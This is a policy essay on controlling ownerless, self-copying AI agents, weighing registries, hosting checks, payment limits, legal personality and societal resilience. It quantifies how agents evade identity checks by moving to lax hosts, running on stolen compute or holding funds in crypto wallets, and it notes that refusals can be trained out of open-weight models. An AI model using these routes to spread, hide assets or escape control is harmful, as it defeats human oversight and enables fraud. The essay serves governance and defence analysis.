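The birth–death model from earlier gives an idea of how many hosts would have to take part. In that example, each running copy of an agent starts 0.5 new copies a day, and people remove copies at a rate of 0.4 per copy per day. If identity checks block a share *b* of the new copies, the lineage shrinks when:

0.5 × (1 − b) < 0.4

So *b* has to be more than 0.2. Blocking just over 20% of copying would eventually make the lineage die out, but this could take a long time. The expected number of copies would halve about every 28 days with 25% blocked, and in less than five days with 50% blocked.

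A few large cloud companies might reach a target of 20% by themselves if agents gave up when a company refused them. But suppose that hosts with half of the market demand identifiers, and that 70% of the copies they refuse are accepted by another host. The checks then block only 15% of copying (0.5 × 0.3), which is below the target, so the lineage keeps growing.

Hosts that don't check their customers may also be slower to deal with complaints. If all the surviving copies end up with such hosts, the takedown rate could fall as well as the copying rate.

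| Scenario | New copies per copy per day | Takedowns per copy per day | What happens to the expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identity checks | 0.5 | 0.4 | Doubles about every 7 days |
| Checks block half, and refused copies give up | 0.25 | 0.4 | Halves about every 5 days |
| Checks cover half, and 70% of refused copies move | 0.425 | 0.4 | Doubles about every 28 days |
| Checks block half, but the remaining hosts remove copies half as fast | 0.25 | 0.2 | Doubles about every 14 days |

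In the last of these scenarios, the agents still spread even though hosts have blocked far more than 20% of copying. The share of hosts that take part is therefore a poor measure of success unless we also know where the agents they turn away go.

Displacement can raise an agent's expenses, because a host that serves customers nobody else will accept can charge them more. The agent in the earlier example had $32 left each week after paying $168 for its model's outputs, so a 19% rise in that bill would use up the remainder. Agents concentrated with a few lax hosts are also easier to find, and those hosts have suppliers of their own. Arbel and colleagues suggest applying legal requirements at points that are hard to avoid, such as access to compute and to the US market.

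Restricting payments raises a similar problem. Hadfield and colleagues warn that strict limits on access to banks and card networks could push agents towards cryptocurrencies, where payments are also hard to reverse. As a first step, they suggest that AI companies train their models to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human has authorised it. That might restrain a closed model, but someone who wanted to release an ownerless agent could download an open-weight model and train the refusal out of it.

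An agent that steals compute is a more serious problem for Ball's argument, because it doesn't need a host to agree to run it. The worm that Guan and colleagues tested ran on hijacked machines. Blycha and colleagues cite Anthropic's research on copying without a data centre when they argue that registering agents is a precondition for a working legal and economic system. But such copying also makes registration less effective, since nobody checks identifiers on a hijacked television box. A registry could still make it harder for such an agent to spend its money or find customers, but it couldn't stop the agent from running on stolen compute.

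### Anonymity and mistaken bans

A register of who owns which agent could also become a record of what people do. Chan and colleagues warn that people who lose their anonymity, or fear losing it, may be less willing to report wrongdoing or express new ideas, and that some could face threats to their safety. Ball shares this concern and would let people post on social media under a false name, perhaps with proof that they are human, but wouldn't let them rent large amounts of compute or order synthetic genetic material anonymously.

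This distinction is harder to apply when an agent does the writing. If every agent has to show whose it is, a dissident who uses one to publish an article is no longer anonymous. A personhood credential would be enough in this case. DiResta, in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, expects that the use of agents will force people to verify that an accountable person is somewhere in the chain, which doesn't require publishing that person's name.

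Keeping names with a neutral third party protects people only as well as the courts do, and a government that prosecutes its critics could obtain their names lawfully. The best protection is a short list of activities that require an identifier. Renting large amounts of compute belongs on that list much more clearly than posting an opinion does.

Knowing who did something also doesn't settle whether it was wrong. One reader of Ball's essay worried that a system for establishing accountability could make the question of wrongdoing "feel more settled than it is". This is a particular problem for a blacklist, because somebody has to decide which agents to put on it. Suppose 1% of 10,000 ownerless agents are criminal. A system that catches 90% of the criminals and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would blacklist 90 criminal agents and 198 honest ones.

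If a court froze an ownerless agent's assets by mistake, the agent would have nobody to appeal for it, unlike an agent with an owner, and it couldn't pay for the compute to keep running. Customers of honest ownerless agents might object to losing them this way, even if some other people wouldn't mind losing a few. Frequent mistakes would also weaken the incentive Ball wants the system to give agents to obey the law. A temporary limit on payments during an investigation would do less damage than an immediate ban.

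### Would a ban be simpler?

Governments could avoid running a blacklist by banning all ownerless agents. Ball thinks this would make things worse, because agents that couldn't earn money legally would turn to crime. They might, for example, blackmail people with secrets pieced together from public data. Ball compares such a ban to the War on Drugs, which made many of the drug trade's problems worse.

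A ban on ownerless agents would create much less of a black market than a ban on a drug does. Banning a drug leaves its users with no legal source, so they pay high prices to criminals. Someone who wants a cheap translation could still legally get it from an agent that has an owner.

Ball is right that a ban would change what the remaining agents do, because it would take away the lawful income some agents survive on. There would probably be fewer ownerless agents, but a larger share of them would commit crimes. Whether this is better depends on how many of the lawful agents would have committed crimes anyway, and there is no evidence about that yet.

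A ban on ownerless agents would still require identification. To enforce it, a hosting company would have to ask every agent to prove that a person is responsible for it. Ball's policy and a ban differ mainly in whether ownerless agents get identifiers of their own.

### Giving agents a legal status

If an agent could own property and appear in court, courts could act against it even when no human was responsible. Companies already have this kind of status, called legal personality. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a law that would allow something similar for AI agents, and Delaware introduced a proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" in July 2026, according to Hadfield and colleagues.

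Under the limited status that Qu and colleagues favour, a court could seize an agent's funds. To stop people from using agents to escape liability, the law would still hold responsible anyone who materially helped to deploy the agent or profited from it, especially if they had left out legally required safeguards.

Seizing assets deters an agent only if it has enough to lose. Suppose a fraud brings in $10,000, which the agent immediately moves out of reach, and there is a 50% chance that a court will later seize everything else the agent owns. The fraud pays unless the agent has more than $20,000 that the court can reach. An agent that saved $32 a week would need about 12 years to save that much. Compulsory insurance could compensate victims in the meantime and would give the insurer a reason to monitor the agent, but many insurers might refuse to cover an agent that nobody owns.

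The most detailed proposal is Arbel and colleagues' algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. They distinguish between "thin" identity, which connects an AI system's actions to a human, and "thick" identity, which picks out the agent itself as something with stable, coherent goals. They think the law needs both, because even a careful owner can fail to predict what an agent will do. Similarly, if a shop worker attacks somebody, the law can punish the worker and not only the shop.

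Thick identity is difficult because it isn't clear what counts as one agent. If an agent makes 17 copies of itself to work on a task, there might be one agent or 18. The copies might use other companies' models as helpers, and most of them might be gone within minutes.

An A-corp avoids this question. Humans would own it, and a public register would list them. An AI manager would hold its master key and could give other agents limited permissions, such as buying things for up to $100. Anything an agent did with a valid permission would count in law as the A-corp's own act, so a court would fine the A-corp without having to work out which copy was responsible.

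An AI managing an A-corp would have good reason to be careful about handing out permissions, because a reckless helper could lose the money and compute the manager needs for its own goals. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to run out of resources and disappear. This incentive works if the AI acts in ways that help it reach its goals, even if it doesn't fear punishment.

The proposal could work well for a company's agents and would also help with abandoned ones. If an A-corp's owner died, the register would still list its name and keys, and a court could take control of any bank account it held. But Arbel and colleagues require identifiable human owners, so someone who wanted to release an ownerless agent wouldn't create an A-corp. An A-corp's manager could also keep some of its savings in a cryptocurrency wallet outside the company, which a court might not be able to reach.

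An A-corp's owners would normally risk only what they had invested. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, likewise treats limited liability as an incentive to register an agent, but courts could "pierce the veil" and pursue the owner personally in some cases. Arbel and colleagues would allow this if an owner had put too little money into the A-corp or used it to hide a fraud. Without this safeguard, somebody could invest $1,000 in a dangerous agent, collect the profits, and lose no more than $1,000 if it caused a disaster.

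Rajagopalan argues that legal personality is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing agents. For two thousand years, the law has recognised nonhuman persons such as Roman associations, corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but it has always dealt with them through human officeholders whom it could question, prosecute and replace. An ownerless agent has no such officeholder. Legal personality alone would let a court name the agent in a case, but it would not provide a representative, assets or a way to stop the agent.

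Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also see no need for personhood, because they think the law can get the same practical results by attributing an agent's acts to humans. This works well when an agent has a known owner but poorly when it has none, a case in which Rajagopalan finds that agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability all fail. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) comes closer to addressing ownerless agents by treating personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can divide up, for instance to create a target that they can sanction.

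All of these proposals depend on identification. To fine an agent, a court has to know which agent it is and be able to find the agent's assets. Legal personality could make identification more attractive to agents, however, since registering might give them access to bank accounts and enforceable contracts.

### Other ways to prevent harm

Identification also has to compete for money and attention with measures that don't depend on it.

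| Measure | Does it work on an agent that won't identify itself? | Does it work on stolen compute? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identification and exclusion** | Yes, wherever companies insist | Only by limiting money and customers | Agents can move to lax hosts |
| **Alignment and weight security** | Yes, if a careful developer made the model | Yes, for the same models | Little effect on deliberate release |
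| **Friction and monitoring** | Yes | Only if the machines' owners are watching | Inconveniences honest customers |
| **Societal resilience** | Yes | Yes | Doesn't stop the agent |
| **Legal personality** | No | No | May leave little to seize |

AI developers can act earliest, by training models to behave well and keeping their weights secure. Those measures would do more than a registry to prevent an escape or a rogue deployment. In July, OpenAI already owned every computer its agents ran on. An identity check by the targets could have been misleading, because some of the attacks came from a sandbox rented by another company's customer. But developers' safeguards are not mandatory, and *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that other people can remove them cheaply, especially from open-weight models.

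Hosting companies and other platforms can slow agents down without identifying them. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated server rental, making fully automated participation more expensive, and requiring a human in sensitive settings. In the earlier example, a copy could spend at most about $9 on each new copy, so a $10 sign-up fee for every new server would stop that lineage from sustaining itself. Most human customers would barely notice the fee, but it would do little to stop an agent funded by stolen money, so platforms would have to combine fees with monitoring.

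Tests by Black and colleagues showed that renting a server is one of the easier steps for an agent, so platforms need these measures.

Chan and colleagues propose "agent channels", which would give agents a separate way into an online service. If a harmful program started spreading between agents, the service could close that channel and keep serving people. To attract agents, the channel would have to be faster or simpler than the one people use. This incentive is weakening as agents get better at using ordinary websites. Chan and colleagues foresaw this when they called the work time-sensitive.

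They also point out that identifiers are useful only if other parties recognise them, but a company can benefit immediately from a system that reviews its agents' actions or reverses their mistakes, even if nobody else has one. That is a good reason not to postpone these simpler measures until a registry exists.

Societal resilience means preparing people and institutions to withstand harm from AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) presents it as a complement to the more common approach of controlling what AI systems can do and who can use them. For instance, fixing software flaws would leave a worm with fewer machines to take over, and delaying suspicious bank transfers would reduce what a phishing agent could earn.

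Resilience has a large advantage over the other measures because it works on agents nobody has found. It could also drive some of them out of business by cutting their income from crime below the cost of their compute. However, an agent that survived would remain outside anyone's control and could try something else. Identification helps people find and exclude particular agents, and resilience limits the damage from those they miss, so the two work well together.

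### Who could build it

Ball doubts that the US government could lead the work, because it lacks the competence and Americans distrust federal identification schemes. The government's lack of a unified system for identifying its own agents supports the doubt about competence. Ball expects state and federal governments to be important partners, but thinks the builder might be a company or non-profit that doesn't exist yet. That organization would have to win the trust of a public that Ball describes as not very trusting.

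Arbel and colleagues are more optimistic about governments. US states already register companies and give each one a number, and could extend those registers to A-corps. Businesses could then check an agent's signature against the register in a fraction of a second. Countries could recognise each other's registers for agents that work across borders, as they already do for companies.

The certificates that let a browser confirm a website's identity are an encouraging precedent for agent identifiers, but a few large cloud companies could not enforce identifiers in the same way. The certificate system handles billions of checks a day, and browsers can warn people about sites that don't use secure connections. A website can't easily avoid those warnings, because its visitors choose the browser. But an agent chooses its own host, so if those cloud companies required identifiers, they would lose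 some customers to hosts that didn't.

A private registry could start with those cloud companies and with owners who want their agents to be trusted. It could test how to record copies, correct mistakes and protect people's names before anyone made registration compulsory. It would have no power over a host that earned its money from unidentified customers. To make that host comply, a government would have to require checks by law, and governments elsewhere would have to do the same or cut off hosts that refused.
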